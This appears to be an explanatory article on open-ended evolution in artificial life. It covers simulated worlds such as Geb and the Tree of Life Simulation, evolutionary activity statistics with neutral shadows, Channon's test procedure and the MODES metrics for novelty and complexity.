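# Open-endedness as an objective in artificial life: how to measure persistent complexity, and why energy makes a poor fitness

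## Evolving worlds on a computer, and what "open-ended" means

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new adaptations or greater complexity without settling into a final state. Life on Earth is the usual example. The term comes mostly from artificial life, a field in which researchers try to understand living things by building software, robots or chemical systems that behave like them. Since about 1990, some of these researchers have tried to build a simulated world in which evolution keeps producing new kinds of organism, but nobody has yet come close to matching what happened on Earth.

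### A small evolving world

Lana Sinapayen's Tree of Life Simulation, which de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) describe in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, is a simple example. It runs on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each creature's genome is a short list: its speed, the most energy it can store, the energy it spends on each offspring, how many offspring it can have in one time step, the age at which it matures, the age at which it must die, and a set of sensors for recognising prey. The creature's "body" is just those values in use. In other worlds, the genome is a program that the computer runs or instructions for building a neural network, so it determines behaviour less directly.

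Energy is a number that rises when a creature feeds and falls as it lives, moves and reproduces. Creatures can eat only other creatures. To eat a neighbour in the same cell, a creature has to detect it. A sensor detects only values within 5 of its own setting, so a speed sensor set to 10 detects neighbours with speeds from 5 to 15. A predator with more energy than its prey takes all of the prey's energy. Otherwise both lose energy. A mature creature clones itself at every step when it has enough energy. Each clone has a 50% chance of being a mutant, and each trait of a mutant has a 60% chance of changing. A creature dies when it runs out of energy or reaches the maximum age.

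The program starts by repeatedly placing random creatures in the middle of the grid, and most die without reproducing. Usually within a few hundred steps, one happens to have a workable set of values, and its descendants fill the grid. Selection drives evolution from then on. For example, if most nearby creatures have speed 17, a creature whose only sensor is a speed sensor set to 10 cannot detect them and starves. A mutant clone with the sensor set to 14 detects speeds from 9 to 19, so it can eat and reproduce. If the neighbours' descendants later reach speed 25, that sensor can no longer detect them.

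The code contains no rule that 14 is a good setting. This is implicit selection, in which organisms have no score and reproduce if they survive under the rules of the simulated world. The alternative is a fitness function, a score the designer writes and uses to choose which organisms reproduce. Sinapayen could have stopped the world every thousand steps, ranked the creatures by speed and copied the fastest ten. The creatures would then have become faster, whether or not speed helped them eat.

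Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, attributes the difference to where evaluation happens. Any evolving system has to generate a behaving individual from a genetic description, evaluate it, and reproduce the successful ones with variation. A designer can write special-purpose code for each of these steps or leave it to the world's own laws. The designer still has a lot of influence when evaluation is left to the world. For his world Tierra, the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a "reaper" that deletes the oldest programs and those that make the most errors. This meant choosing how much an error counts toward deletion, although Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that nothing in Tierra was predefined "except for the physics and chemistry of the universe they live in".

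Five worlds come up again and again in this literature:

- Tierra, which Ray introduced in 1991, holds self-copying machine-code programs that compete for memory and processor time.
- Avida, a successor from the early 1990s, also holds self-copying programs, and an experimenter can pay them in extra processor time for carrying out listed computations.
- Polyworld, by Larry Yaeger, is a flat landscape on which creatures with simple vision and neural-network brains eat, fight and mate.
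- Geb, by Alastair Channon, is a grid of agents with evolved neural networks, where selection comes from the agents' dealings with one another.
- Lenia, by Bert Chan, is a smooth relative of the Game of Life in which blob-like patterns hold together and glide about, and since it has no built-in genome the experimenter usually supplies the evolution by varying the rules.

### Why stagnation is the problem

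Worlds like these tend to adapt fast and then stall. Every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which only neutral changes still appeared, according to Taylor, Bedau and colleagues in *Open-Ended Evolution*, their report on a 2015 workshop in York. A 2019 press release from the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) in Tokyo describes similar limits across the field, in both the complexity and the novelty that simulations can produce. De Pinho and Sinapayen, writing in March 2026, still knew of no artificial system as open-ended as the biosphere.

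In *Open-Ended Evolution and Open-Endedness*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10<sup>12</sup> living species of microbe, and explain that most scientists expect the biosphere to keep producing novelty because the mechanisms that produced the last four billion years of life are all still operating. This argument is a bit weak, because Tierra's mechanisms don't change during a run either, and Tierra stalls. Richard Lenski's group has better evidence from populations of the bacterium *E. coli* that it has been growing in the laboratory since 1988. Taylor and colleagues report that fitness in these populations has kept rising, and that the function that best fits the curve has no upper limit. One population also gained a drastically new trait, the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen.

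Some of the York participants doubted that the simulations were failing at all. Simon McGregor thought it might be sensible to start by assuming that artificial worlds are open-ended too and just need more time and room. Others were sure that the simulations lacked some necessary ingredient. Watching a stalled run will not settle the disagreement, because a world that has stopped looks the same as one that is very slow.

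### The York and Tokyo categories

The word "open-ended" is ambiguous. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) points out that an "end" can be a stopping point or a goal. A roll of the dice has no goal but is over at once. A system that loops through the same states forever never stops, yet it has already reached its end state. Biological evolution has neither a goal nor, so far, a stopping point. In their review of the literature, Banzhaf and colleagues found that researchers had equated open-endedness with perpetual novelty, with "unbounded" evolution as measured by certain statistics, with continual growth of complexity, and even with life.

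The York participants gave up on a single definition. They listed behaviours that an observer could look for, and kept these apart from the mechanisms that might produce them. The organisers of later workshops regrouped the list in 2019, after a meeting in Tokyo. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, sets out how the one list maps onto the other:

| York category | What has to keep happening | Tokyo type |
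|---|---|---|
| 1a. Adaptive novelty | New adaptations appear | 1 |
| 1b. Adaptive novelty | New kinds of entities appear | 1 |
| 1c. Adaptive novelty | Major transitions occur | 3 |
| 1d. Adaptive novelty | The ability to evolve itself evolves | 2 |
| 2a. Growth of complexity | The most complex entities become more complex | 1 |
| 2b. Growth of complexity | Interactions become more complex, as in a food web | 1 |
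| (none) | Semantic evolution: new meanings arise | 4 |

In a major transition, existing individuals form a new kind of individual and can no longer reproduce on their own, as when single cells became the cells of an animal. Evolvability (York 1d) covers changes such as the arrival of a genetic code, after which mutation and selection had far more to act on. Every row describes something a system must keep doing, so one new adaptation, or even one major transition, is not open-ended evolution.

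The Tokyo list merges four of the York subtypes into Type 1, the ongoing generation of "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions", and gives evolvability and major transitions their own types. The only addition is semantic evolution, which suits languages and technologies better than organisms; at York, Takashi Ikegami had described the growing vocabulary of tags on a photo-sharing site. The editors who added it acknowledged that it might be only a special case of Type 1. Channon thinks the regrouping reflects an order of difficulty, since it is hard to imagine a self-contained simulation reaching Type 2 or Type 3 without first reaching Type 1. But Type 1 no longer separates novelty from complexity, as the York list did, and it relies heavily on the word "interesting". The York list is therefore more useful for describing exactly what a given world has done.

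*Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, Bedau and colleagues, 2024) reports considerable agreement about these hallmarks but much less about what produces them.

### Variation, innovation and emergence

Neither list includes a standard for how new a thing has to be. Banzhaf and colleagues sort novelties by how much they change one's description of the system. Variation gives a new value to something already in the description, such as the length of a finch's beak or a bit in a genome. Innovation adds a new type of thing, such as a new species in an ecosystem. Emergence adds a concept the description had no place for, as when solitary animals become a colony. They count innovation and emergence as open-ended but leave out variation, because any changing system varies.

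Whether a change counts as variation or innovation depends on the description one starts from. In the Tree of Life Simulation, the code fixes the list of traits, so a mutation can only produce variation at the level of traits. But the creatures also separate into branches that look like species, and an observer of the same run whose description lists species would count each new branch as an innovation.

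Taylor keeps the scheme but renames its parts exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty. In simulated animals, limbs of a new length would be exploratory, legs would be expansive if earlier creatures moved like snakes, and flight would be transformational if earlier creatures stayed on the ground. Unlike Banzhaf and colleagues, Taylor counts a steady supply of exploratory novelty as open-ended, because a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to search within the lifetime of the universe. That is true, but most builders hope for new machinery rather than an endless supply of limb lengths. New machinery here means a heritable mechanism that does something its ancestors could not do, such as a sensor or a copying routine.

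### What researchers disagree about

The main disagreement is whether continuing novelty is enough for open-endedness or whether complexity must grow as well. At York, Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that novelty is enough, partly because a finite universe cannot supply unlimited levels of complexity. His paper with Baumgaertner and colleagues gives the arithmetic. If *m* entities combine to make one entity at the next level up, then an entity *k* levels up contains *m*<sup>*k*</sup> of the basic ones. With *m* = 10, one individual at the sixth level takes a million basic parts and a population of a thousand takes a billion, so computer memory runs out quickly. Bacteria also count against requiring growing complexity, since they have kept producing novelty for billions of years while remaining fairly simple.

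Channon objected at York that new adaptations alone are too easy to produce. If bit strings can vary in length and longer ones reproduce more, new adaptive traits will appear for as long as the run lasts, but the result would be uninteresting. Channon therefore also asked for a sustained rise in accumulated adaptive success, but wanted to keep growing complexity out of the definition so that researchers could still ask whether open-ended evolution *causes* complexity to grow. (Channon's later procedure does include a test for complexity, as part of Tokyo Type 1.) The bit strings are also a problem for those who define open-endedness by growing complexity, because by the crudest measure, length, the strings become more complex without limit. Progress on the dispute therefore requires better ways to measure novelty and complexity.

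Some tests treat open-endedness as a yes-or-no property that depends on whether a measured quantity is bounded (it levels off) or unbounded (it keeps growing as the run continues). Banzhaf and colleagues conjecture that no finite system can be open-ended in the strict, theoretical sense, and settle for "effectively" open-ended, meaning that there is still room for innovation or emergence. David Ackley argued similarly at York that each major transition produces larger, slower and fewer individuals, until the population is one. De Vladar, Santos and Szathmáry, whose scheme Channon cites, instead distinguish weak, strong and ultimate open-endedness, ranging from new forms that can appear indefinitely to an indefinite increase in complexity. Emily Dolson split the property into separate potentials for change, novelty, complexity and ecological diversity, so a world can do well on one and badly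 on another.

In practice, researchers have to adopt some version of the graded view because every run is finite. They can report at most that a quantity was still rising when the run stopped, and how long the run was. Taylor and colleagues suggest wording claims this way.

### When the measure becomes the target

The usual warning against selecting for a measure of novelty or complexity is Goodhart's law: once people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. This happens through proxy gaming, which means raising a measured quantity without producing what it was meant to stand for. In a call centre, for example, the number of calls that staff finish in an hour may be a fair sign of who is good at the job. If the centre starts paying staff by that number, some may hurry callers off the line and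 hang up on the difficult ones. The number then goes up while fewer customers get help.

Proxy gaming can happen without anyone intending it. In an evolving population, a mutation that raises the score spreads, even if it does so in a way the designer didn't have in mind. If a designer rewarded length in the hope of getting complexity, Channon's bit strings would pass for a success.

### Timeline

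Ray published Tierra in 1991, and Mark Bedau and Norman Packard published the first evolutionary activity statistics, which track how long evolved components persist, in 1992. Both papers are in the same conference proceedings, which some authors date to 1991 and others to 1992. Avida and Polyworld followed within a few years, and Channon was applying activity statistics to Geb by 2001. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that rewards new behavior and ignores progress toward a goal. The York workshop met in 2015 and the Tokyo one in 2018. POET, a system that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that must cross them, came out in 2019, as did the first journal papers on Lenia. Since 2024 researchers have also searched simulated worlds by using foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data, to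 judge or vary what a simulation produces.

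## Measuring lasting adaptive success: evolutionary activity statistics

Most new genes in an evolving population are useless and soon vanish, so a count of new genes is a poor measure of adaptation. Evolutionary activity statistics give weight to the genes that last. A gene still in use after thousands of generations probably helps its carriers, because mutation would otherwise have broken it. Bedau and Packard (1992) first proposed measuring evolution this way in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*. The usual version today needs only a record of what existed when, so it works on fossils as well as on software.

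### Counting how long things last

The experimenter first chooses a component, the unit whose persistence the test will track, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a species. At regular intervals, the software then records which components are present in the population. Only components in use should count, so a gene that no creature expresses counts as absent.

Each component *i* earns one point for every snapshot in which it exists. This is its activity increment:

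Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = 1 if component *i* exists at time *t*, and 0 otherwise.

Its evolutionary activity is the number of points it has earned so far:

*a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(0) + Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(1) + … + Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) if component *i* exists at time *t*, and 0 otherwise.

A component's activity is zero while it is extinct. If the component reappears, its activity resumes from its previous total, which does not increase during its absence.

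Four figures then describe the whole population at time *t*:

- Diversity, *D*(*t*), is the number of components present.
- Total activity, *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*), is the sum of their activities. Its full name is total cumulative evolutionary activity.
- Mean activity is *A*<sub>cum</sub>(*t*) divided by *D*(*t*).
- Median activity is the middle value when the components present are ranked by activity.

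Total activity equals diversity times mean activity, so it can grow because there are more components or because they are older. A fifth statistic, new activity, shows whether useful components are still appearing. Computing it requires a way to tell which components are useful.

### Subtracting the effect of chance

A useless gene can last a long time by luck. To measure how much luck contributes, the experimenter creates a parallel copy of the run, called a neutral shadow. Whenever a creature is born in the real run, randomly chosen parents in the shadow reproduce, with the same mutation rate. Whenever a real creature dies, a randomly chosen shadow creature dies too. Births and deaths match between the two runs, but a gene's usefulness doesn't affect how long it lasts in the shadow.

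In the original method, the shadow population ran alongside the real one from start to finish. Channon pointed out in *Passing the ALife test* (2001) that the two populations diverge. After a million time steps, the shadow contains whatever random selection left, which may be nothing like the real population, so comparing them no longer shows what chance would have done to the creatures that actually evolved.

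Channon's solution is to reset the shadow. Right after each snapshot, the software copies the real population and its activity history into the shadow. The two then run separately until the next snapshot, one under real selection and the other under random selection. The experimenter compares them component by component:

Δ<sup>N</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) = Δ<sup>R</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) − Δ<sup>S</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*)

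Here R stands for the real run, S for the shadow and N for "normalized". A component gains a point if it is present only in the real run, loses one if it is present only in the shadow, and otherwise keeps the same score. Its normalized activity, *a*<sup>N</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*), is the running sum of these points, except that it is zero while the component is absent from the real run. For a component with no effect on survival, the real run and the shadow are interchangeable, so gains and losses tend to cancel out, whereas a component that selection favours keeps gaining points.

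The same symmetry provides a threshold for usefulness. If chance alone pushed some component down to −10, it could as easily have pushed another up to 10. The experimenter therefore finds the most negative normalized activity in the run and drops the minus sign. A component counts as "new" at the one snapshot where it first reaches this threshold, and new activity is

*A*<sup>N</sup><sub>new</sub>(*t*) = (1 / *D*(*t*)) × the sum of *a*<sup>N</sup><sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) over the components that are new at time *t*.

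### A worked example

Suppose a world has three genes. Gene A is useful. Gene B does nothing, but each genome carries many copies of it, so it rarely disappears by chance. Gene C also does nothing, and first arises by mutation just before snapshot 3. The real population and its shadow start out identical, with genes A and B. In the rows marked "real / shadow", 1 means the gene is present and 0 means it is absent.

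| | Snapshot 1 | Snapshot 2 | Snapshot 3 | Snapshot 4 | Snapshot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: real / shadow | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| A: raw activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| A: normalized activity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B: real / shadow | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| B: raw activity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B: normalized activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: real / shadow | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
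| C: raw activity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C: normalized activity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total raw activity | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Total normalized activity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A and B look equally successful by raw activity. Normalized activity separates them, because B would also have survived under random selection. C gains a point at snapshot 3 because it appears only in the real run. It loses that point at snapshot 5, when C is gone from the real population but still present in the shadow, which started from the population at snapshot 4.

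At snapshot 4, the three normalized activities are 2, 0 and 1, so their median is 1. The raw median is 4. If the threshold, taken from a longer run, were 2, A would reach it at snapshot 4. New activity would be 2/3 at that snapshot and zero at every other, because a gene can be new only once.

### Classes of long-term dynamics

An experimenter then looks at how these figures change over thousands of snapshots. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, sort systems into three classes, and Channon later split the third into 3a, 3b and 3c:

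| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3a. Unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 3b. Unbounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | unbounded |
| 3c. Unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

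Every version of class 3 requires both a steady supply of useful new components and unlimited growth in total activity. Neither condition is enough alone, because a world could keep producing useful genes while losing old ones just as fast, or keep the same old genes forever and produce nothing new. Skusa and Bedau later put the second case in its own class, "uncreative". Some papers include this class in the numbering, which makes the top class number 4.

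Bedau and colleagues call a quantity "unbounded" if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time, has a limit above zero as time goes to infinity, which means it must grow at least in proportion to time. A total that grew as the square root of time would count as bounded, even though it would never level off.

### Channon's five steps

In 2024 Channon turned these statistics into a procedure that tests for Tokyo Type 1:

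1. Compute raw total activity. If it levels off, the system cannot reach the top class and the test is over. This step is cheap because it needs no shadow.
2. Build a shadow that resets after each snapshot, and compute the normalized statistics.
3. Classify the system. It passes if new activity stays positive and both total and median normalized activity are unbounded.
4. Enlarge the world and check whether the highest diversity and complexity rise.
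5. Measure how fast they rise as the world grows.

The third step defines "interesting", the vague word in the description of Type 1. Channon counts a new kind of entity as interesting if it carries a new component whose normalized activity has passed the threshold. This excludes anything that looks striking but gives no advantage.

Steps 4 and 5 deal with a limit that affects every system. A component's score can keep growing for as long as the system runs, but a finite world has room for only so many different components. Ackley and Small's indefinite scalability avoids this problem by allowing a system to level off, provided it levels off higher each time someone enlarges the world. Channon recommends that researchers report how large a world they tried, as well as how long they ran it.

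The procedure measures complexity by counting the different components in a single individual, such as its different active genes. This is crude, though the number of genes correlates with the complexity of organisms if plants are excluded. Step 5 is included because a system could scale indefinitely and still be useless in practice if each small gain in complexity required an enormous increase in computing.

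### The fossil record and three simulations

*A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) applied the early statistics to life on Earth and to two simple simulations. For life on Earth, the components were taxonomic families, because records are much more complete for families than for species. One data set covered 7,111 families of all kinds, and the other covered 3,358 families of marine animals. Both started at the Cambrian explosion, and in both, total activity grew faster than linearly with time.

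The two simulations had no such trend. In Evita, programs on a 40 by 40 grid compete only by copying themselves faster. Most of the improvement came at the very beginning, and then the population drifted among about equally good programs. In Bugs, creatures feed on small blocks of nine sites and evolve cycles of movement around them. Longer cycles are better because they support more creatures, but no cycle can have more than nine stops. In the run the researchers show, at least three major innovations appeared in the first fifth, followed only by drift.

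A year later Bedau and colleagues tested Echo, John Holland's more elaborate world, in which agents fight, trade and mate according to whether their strings of letters match. They varied the mutation rate, the chance of interaction and the resources agents needed to stay alive across the whole workable range. Echo never got beyond class 2, whereas the fossil record was in class 3a. One genotype took over when there was almost no mutation, but when mutation was near its maximum, nearly every child had a new genotype, so nothing useful could spread.

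The result for life is weaker than it looks, because nobody can run a shadow of the biosphere. Bedau and colleagues argue that badly adapted families would have died out before leaving fossils, so the record has already filtered out chance. That is plausible, but total activity since the Permian extinction has grown mainly because the number of families has grown, and that number is inflated because recent rocks yield more fossils than old ones. In the 1997 paper, they also acknowledge that the fossil curve resembles the opening stretch of a Bugs run, before the population settles, so life may still be in a very long opening stretch.

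### Geb

Geb is the only self-contained artificial system reported to pass step 3. In its original form, up to 400 agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with no food. An agent can turn, move forward, mate with the agent in front or kill it. Its neural network takes inputs from the networks of nearby agents. Every run starts with agents whose genome is a single bit.

Geb passed the original version of the test in 2001. Channon then looked for faults in the test and found that the shadow drifts and that the mean is easy to inflate. When the median replaced the mean, Geb no longer passed, because the normalized median seemed to level off. But this result also relied on a drifting shadow, so Channon did not trust it either.

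In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon reported 20 more runs with a shadow that reset every 1,000 time steps. The components were roughly equivalent to active genes. No normalized activity fell below −30, so Channon set the threshold at 30. Fifteen runs reached class 3b, with positive new activity and a median that kept rising. Three of the others effectively died out, and two got stuck when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames the small world, which has room for only one or two species at a time.

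It is much less clear what evolved. The first species to dominate turns on the spot while trying to kill and mate, and its members keep one another active through their network connections. Then "rebels" evolve, and they turn to face these agents and attack them. After that, the networks become too complicated for anyone to work out what they do. This is a serious gap for a builder who wants new machinery, because the statistics show that genes remain useful but not what they do.

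Channon took the system through the last two steps in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (2019). The experiment varied the world's side length from 10 to 80 squares and the maximum number of neurons per agent from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. Channon measured complexity as the number of different active genes in the most complex agent. Complexity levelled off when only one of the limits increased, but kept rising across the whole range when both increased together.

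This pattern rules out two trivial explanations: that the extra genes were just noise that bigger networks have room for, and that bigger populations simply offered more chances to find an unusually complex agent. Raising the neuron limit alone would have been enough in the first case, and enlarging the world alone would have been enough in the second.

However, the rise was only logarithmic. In the fitted formula, each doubling of both limits adds about 1.9 genes, which gives about 16 for the largest world tested. Channon extended the formula to a world with sides of 80 million squares, 6.4 quadrillion agents and up to 160 million neurons in each agent. The most complex agent would have about 53 active genes, only 37 more than in the largest world tested, even though the population would be a trillion times larger. The worm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Channon notes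 that Earth has far more microbes than this imaginary world has agents, so life might scale just as slowly. Even so, adding computing power alone is a poor strategy for anyone working with Geb.

### The Tree of Life Simulation

de Pinho and Sinapayen put the Tree of Life Simulation through the first three steps in 2026, with 20 runs of 2 million time steps each. They treated each value of a trait as a gene, so "speed 3" and "speed 4" were separate components. Raw total activity looked unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8, which they describe as a partial pass of step 1.

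No run passed step 3. New activity was almost always zero, and total and median normalized activity tended to fall below zero. de Pinho and Sinapayen suggest that random selection preserves a wider variety of genes in the shadow, so most of them exist only there. But a gene that is missing from the real population counts as zero, so the negative totals must come from genes that reappeared there. Speed 17, for example, can arise by mutation repeatedly. It loses a point each time it appears only in the shadow, and those losses count once a real creature has speed 17 again.

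If this is right, the choice of component also made it harder to register new activity, because a very negative gene raises the threshold for all the others. The list of genes also leaves out the creatures' sensors, which determine what they can eat. The failure in all 20 runs is therefore less serious than it seems. De Pinho and Sinapayen propose repeating the test with individuals or species as components.

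### How the test can go wrong

The choice of component affected the result for Geb too. Whole genotypes would have been a bad choice because many mutations have no effect on the creature. Such a mutation still creates a new genotype, and the old one stops accumulating activity. Channon first tracked the complete rules by which networks grow, then only the parts of each rule where a mutation usually matters. He had a good reason to narrow the components, but such choices let the person running the test change the outcome. Someone comparing two systems should check that their components are of a similar kind.

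Researchers also have to choose the components in advance, so the test cannot directly detect a kind of entity that did not exist when the run began. Bedau and colleagues call this the "emergence" problem. They expect major innovations to show up at other levels anyway, as the origin of multicellular life would have in statistics on cell types. That seems reasonable for an event this large, but less so for a modest new organ built from existing genes.

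Deciding whether a curve has reached a plateau is another weak point. de Pinho and Sinapayen judged their curves by eye and could not classify 8 of the 20 in step 1. Channon's classification of Geb also depends on reading trends from graphs, although those rise more steadily. Fitting curves to the data would at least make the judgement repeatable.

Useful genes that never change cause a different problem. If one of a population's ten genes is essential and stays forever while the other nine come and go, the essential gene gains a point at every snapshot. The shadow often loses that gene, so mean activity rises without limit. Channon switched to the median for this reason. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), point out that the median fails in the same way once more than half of the components are essential. With six permanent genes out of ten, the median rises forever,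 even if the other four produce only a bounded amount of adaptation.

Channon regards long-lived genes as normal, since humans share many genes with mice, flies and even plants. The test also requires new activity, so a completely frozen population would fail. But a population with a large frozen core and a trickle of short-lived improvements could pass, and whether that counts as open-ended is a matter of opinion. Experimenters can at least check for this by reporting how many of the final components are recent.

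Some systems may fail this test even though they keep adapting. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley simulated hosts and parasites that evolve against each other. A successful defence spreads quickly, which puts pressure on the parasites to overcome it, and it becomes useless once they do. Adaptation never stops, but no component lasts long enough to score highly. Maley suggested also counting components that spread faster than they would by chance, which would detect improvements that are soon replaced.

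Researchers have also checked whether the test wrongly passes systems that clearly should fail. In 2005 Stout and Spector tried populations under pure random drift, populations with a fixed fitness function, and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals. None reached the top class, which they attributed largely to component-by-component subtraction. They also found a trade-off in designing fitness functions. Under a fixed function, good genes last but new ones stop appearing, while a changing function keeps new genes appearing but makes the old ones lose their value. Channon quotes them as calling a function that both preserves good genes and keeps producing new ones "a tall order".

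Maley had reported more success in 1999 with a model in which parasites spread across an empty grid and compete to match fixed patterns of 32 bits. Its statistics put it in the top class, although Maley added that nobody would be satisfied with it as open-ended evolution. Channon rejects the claim because the model had less new activity than its shadow and the runs covered only the period when the population was still expanding into empty space, which increases diversity whether or not the population is adapting.

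Dolson and colleagues still consider it "relatively easy" to build a system that reaches the top class without being what researchers want. That seems to conflict with the record, because by 2024 Channon could name only one artificial system, Geb, that had passed the current version of the test. But few people have tried. A resetting shadow is difficult to add to many simulations, because the programmer has to find every point at which selection acts and replace it with a random choice. Dolson and colleagues proposed a simpler persistence filter, which counts only components whose descendants are still alive a set number of generations later, but Channon objects that it does not remove persistence due to chance. Even for step 1, which takes little effort to apply, Channon lists only two artificial systems that pass, Geb and an ecosystem simulation by Pichler. With so few attempts, the fact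 that only Geb has passed the full test is weak evidence that the test is hard.

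## Measuring novelty, diversity and complexity

Activity statistics measure how long useful genes last, but provide little information about how complex the creatures carrying them have become. The full test also needs a resetting shadow, which few people have built. Dolson and colleagues designed the MODES toolbox (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems) with both problems in mind. It is a free C++ library that researchers can add to an existing simulation. It gives four numbers instead of a single overall result, so researchers can see which of them a new setting improves.

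### The persistence filter

Most mutants fail, and counting them would swamp any measure of novelty. The toolbox filters them out by counting only organisms whose descendants survive. At generation *A*, it gives every organism its own label, which offspring inherit, and *t* generations later it checks which labels remain. If every organism alive by then descends from organisms 2 and 5, only the genotypes of those two count as persistent at generation *A*. The results for generation *A* are therefore not available until *t* generations later.

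The experimenter has to choose *t*, the filter length. A few generations are enough to remove harmful mutants. Neutral mutants, which neither help nor harm, take much longer because only luck removes them. In a well-mixed asexual population of *N* individuals with no selection, the median time for all but one of today's lineages to die out is 2*N* generations. Sometimes it takes far longer, so a filter long enough to remove nearly every lineage that survives by luck might be impractical. Selection shortens the wait a lot, and Dolson and colleagues found that *t* = *N* worked well enough in Avida. Shorter filters made the results much noisier, and longer ones helped only slightly. A comparison of two worlds should use the same ratio of *t* to population size, with *t* measured in generations rather than time steps.

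Two persistent genotypes may still differ only at sites that have no effect on fitness. The software therefore deletes each site in turn, or replaces it with something known to have no effect, and measures fitness. If fitness falls, the site is informative. A component is the sequence of informative sites. In Avida, the software has to replace instructions rather than delete them, because the distance between two instructions can carry information. In a world without a fitness function, the average number of offspring can be used in place of fitness.

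This test misses interactions between sites. If a genome has two copies of a useful gene, it can lose either without harm, so neither copy counts as informative. Dolson and colleagues warn that fragile genomes may therefore look more complex than robust ones. Testing pairs of sites would help, and a genome of 100 sites has only 4,950 pairs, but nobody can test every combination of sites.

### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

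Let *F* be the set of components that pass the filter now, *F*′ the set that passed at the previous measurement, and *S* the set that passed at any earlier measurement. Suppose components A, B and C pass now, with shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. A and D passed at the previous measurement, and C passed once, at a much earlier measurement.

| Metric | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Change | number of components in *F* but not in *F*′ | 2 (B and C) |
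| Novelty | number of components in *F* but not in *S* | 1 (B) |
| Complexity | largest number of informative sites in any component of *F* | 14, if A, B and C have 12, 14 and 9 |
| Ecology | −Σ *P*(*c*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*c*), where *P*(*c*) is the share of component *c* in *F* | 1.5 bits |

A population with high change but no novelty is returning to old forms. Frozen genes, which inflate activity statistics, add nothing to the change metric because they never change. The ecology metric is Shannon entropy, which rises when there are more components and when their shares are more equal. One component gives 0 bits, and four equally common ones give 2 bits.

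Dolson and colleagues recommend testing whether a quantity is bounded by fitting several curves to the data and checking whether the best one has an upper limit. The result for Lenski's bacteria came from this method. However, the answer depends on which curves the experimenter tries, and over a finite run a logarithm can look much like a curve that levels off very late. The criterion is also looser than the one in the original activity statistics, because growth as the square root of time would count as unbounded.

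### What the toolbox showed in two known systems

Dolson and colleagues tried the metrics on systems whose behaviour they already understood. One was the NK landscape, a standard artificial fitness function. A genome has *N* bits, and each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and the next *K* bits. A higher *K* gives more local peaks, which are genomes that no single mutation can improve. The basic runs had 200 organisms with 20-bit genomes and *K* = 3, and the other runs mostly varied one setting at a time.

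Change fell close to zero in the basic runs, as expected for a simple evolutionary algorithm that has stopped improving. Doubling the mutation rate raised change and was the only setting that still reliably produced novelty at the end. Fitness sharing, in which similar organisms lower one another's fitness, also raised change and was the only setting that reliably raised ecology. It added no novelty by the end, presumably because the population was cycling through genomes it had already tried. Switching between two landscapes every 500 generations caused bursts of change that soon faded.

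Complexity usually climbed to the maximum the genome allowed, 20 sites in most settings, and stopped there. Every bit is informative on a local peak, because changing any of them lowers fitness, so a poor peak gets the same complexity score as the best one.

An experiment in Avida compared an empty environment, where programs compete only to copy themselves quickly, with one that also rewards nine logic functions, using 30 runs for each. In the empty environment, complexity rose quickly, fell and then levelled off, probably because selection favoured simpler copying code. With the logic functions it kept rising, although the nine tasks must eventually run out. Change and novelty were almost identical in Avida, so programs rarely returned to earlier genotypes.

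The metrics therefore respond sensibly to familiar settings. Whether they would recognise open-ended evolution is harder to say, since neither system has it.

### Does persistence show adaptation?

Channon fairly objects that the filter does not remove persistence due to chance. With *t* = *N*, a population under no selection would usually still have more than one surviving lineage. However long the filter is, at least one lineage passes unless the population dies out.

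In the NK results, Dolson and colleagues attribute the lasting novelty at the high mutation rate to drift, which kept new lineages going for longer than *t*. But the same mutation rate reduced complexity, because organisms had more trouble staying on a peak. Anyone judging the settings by novelty alone would have chosen one where selection had less control.

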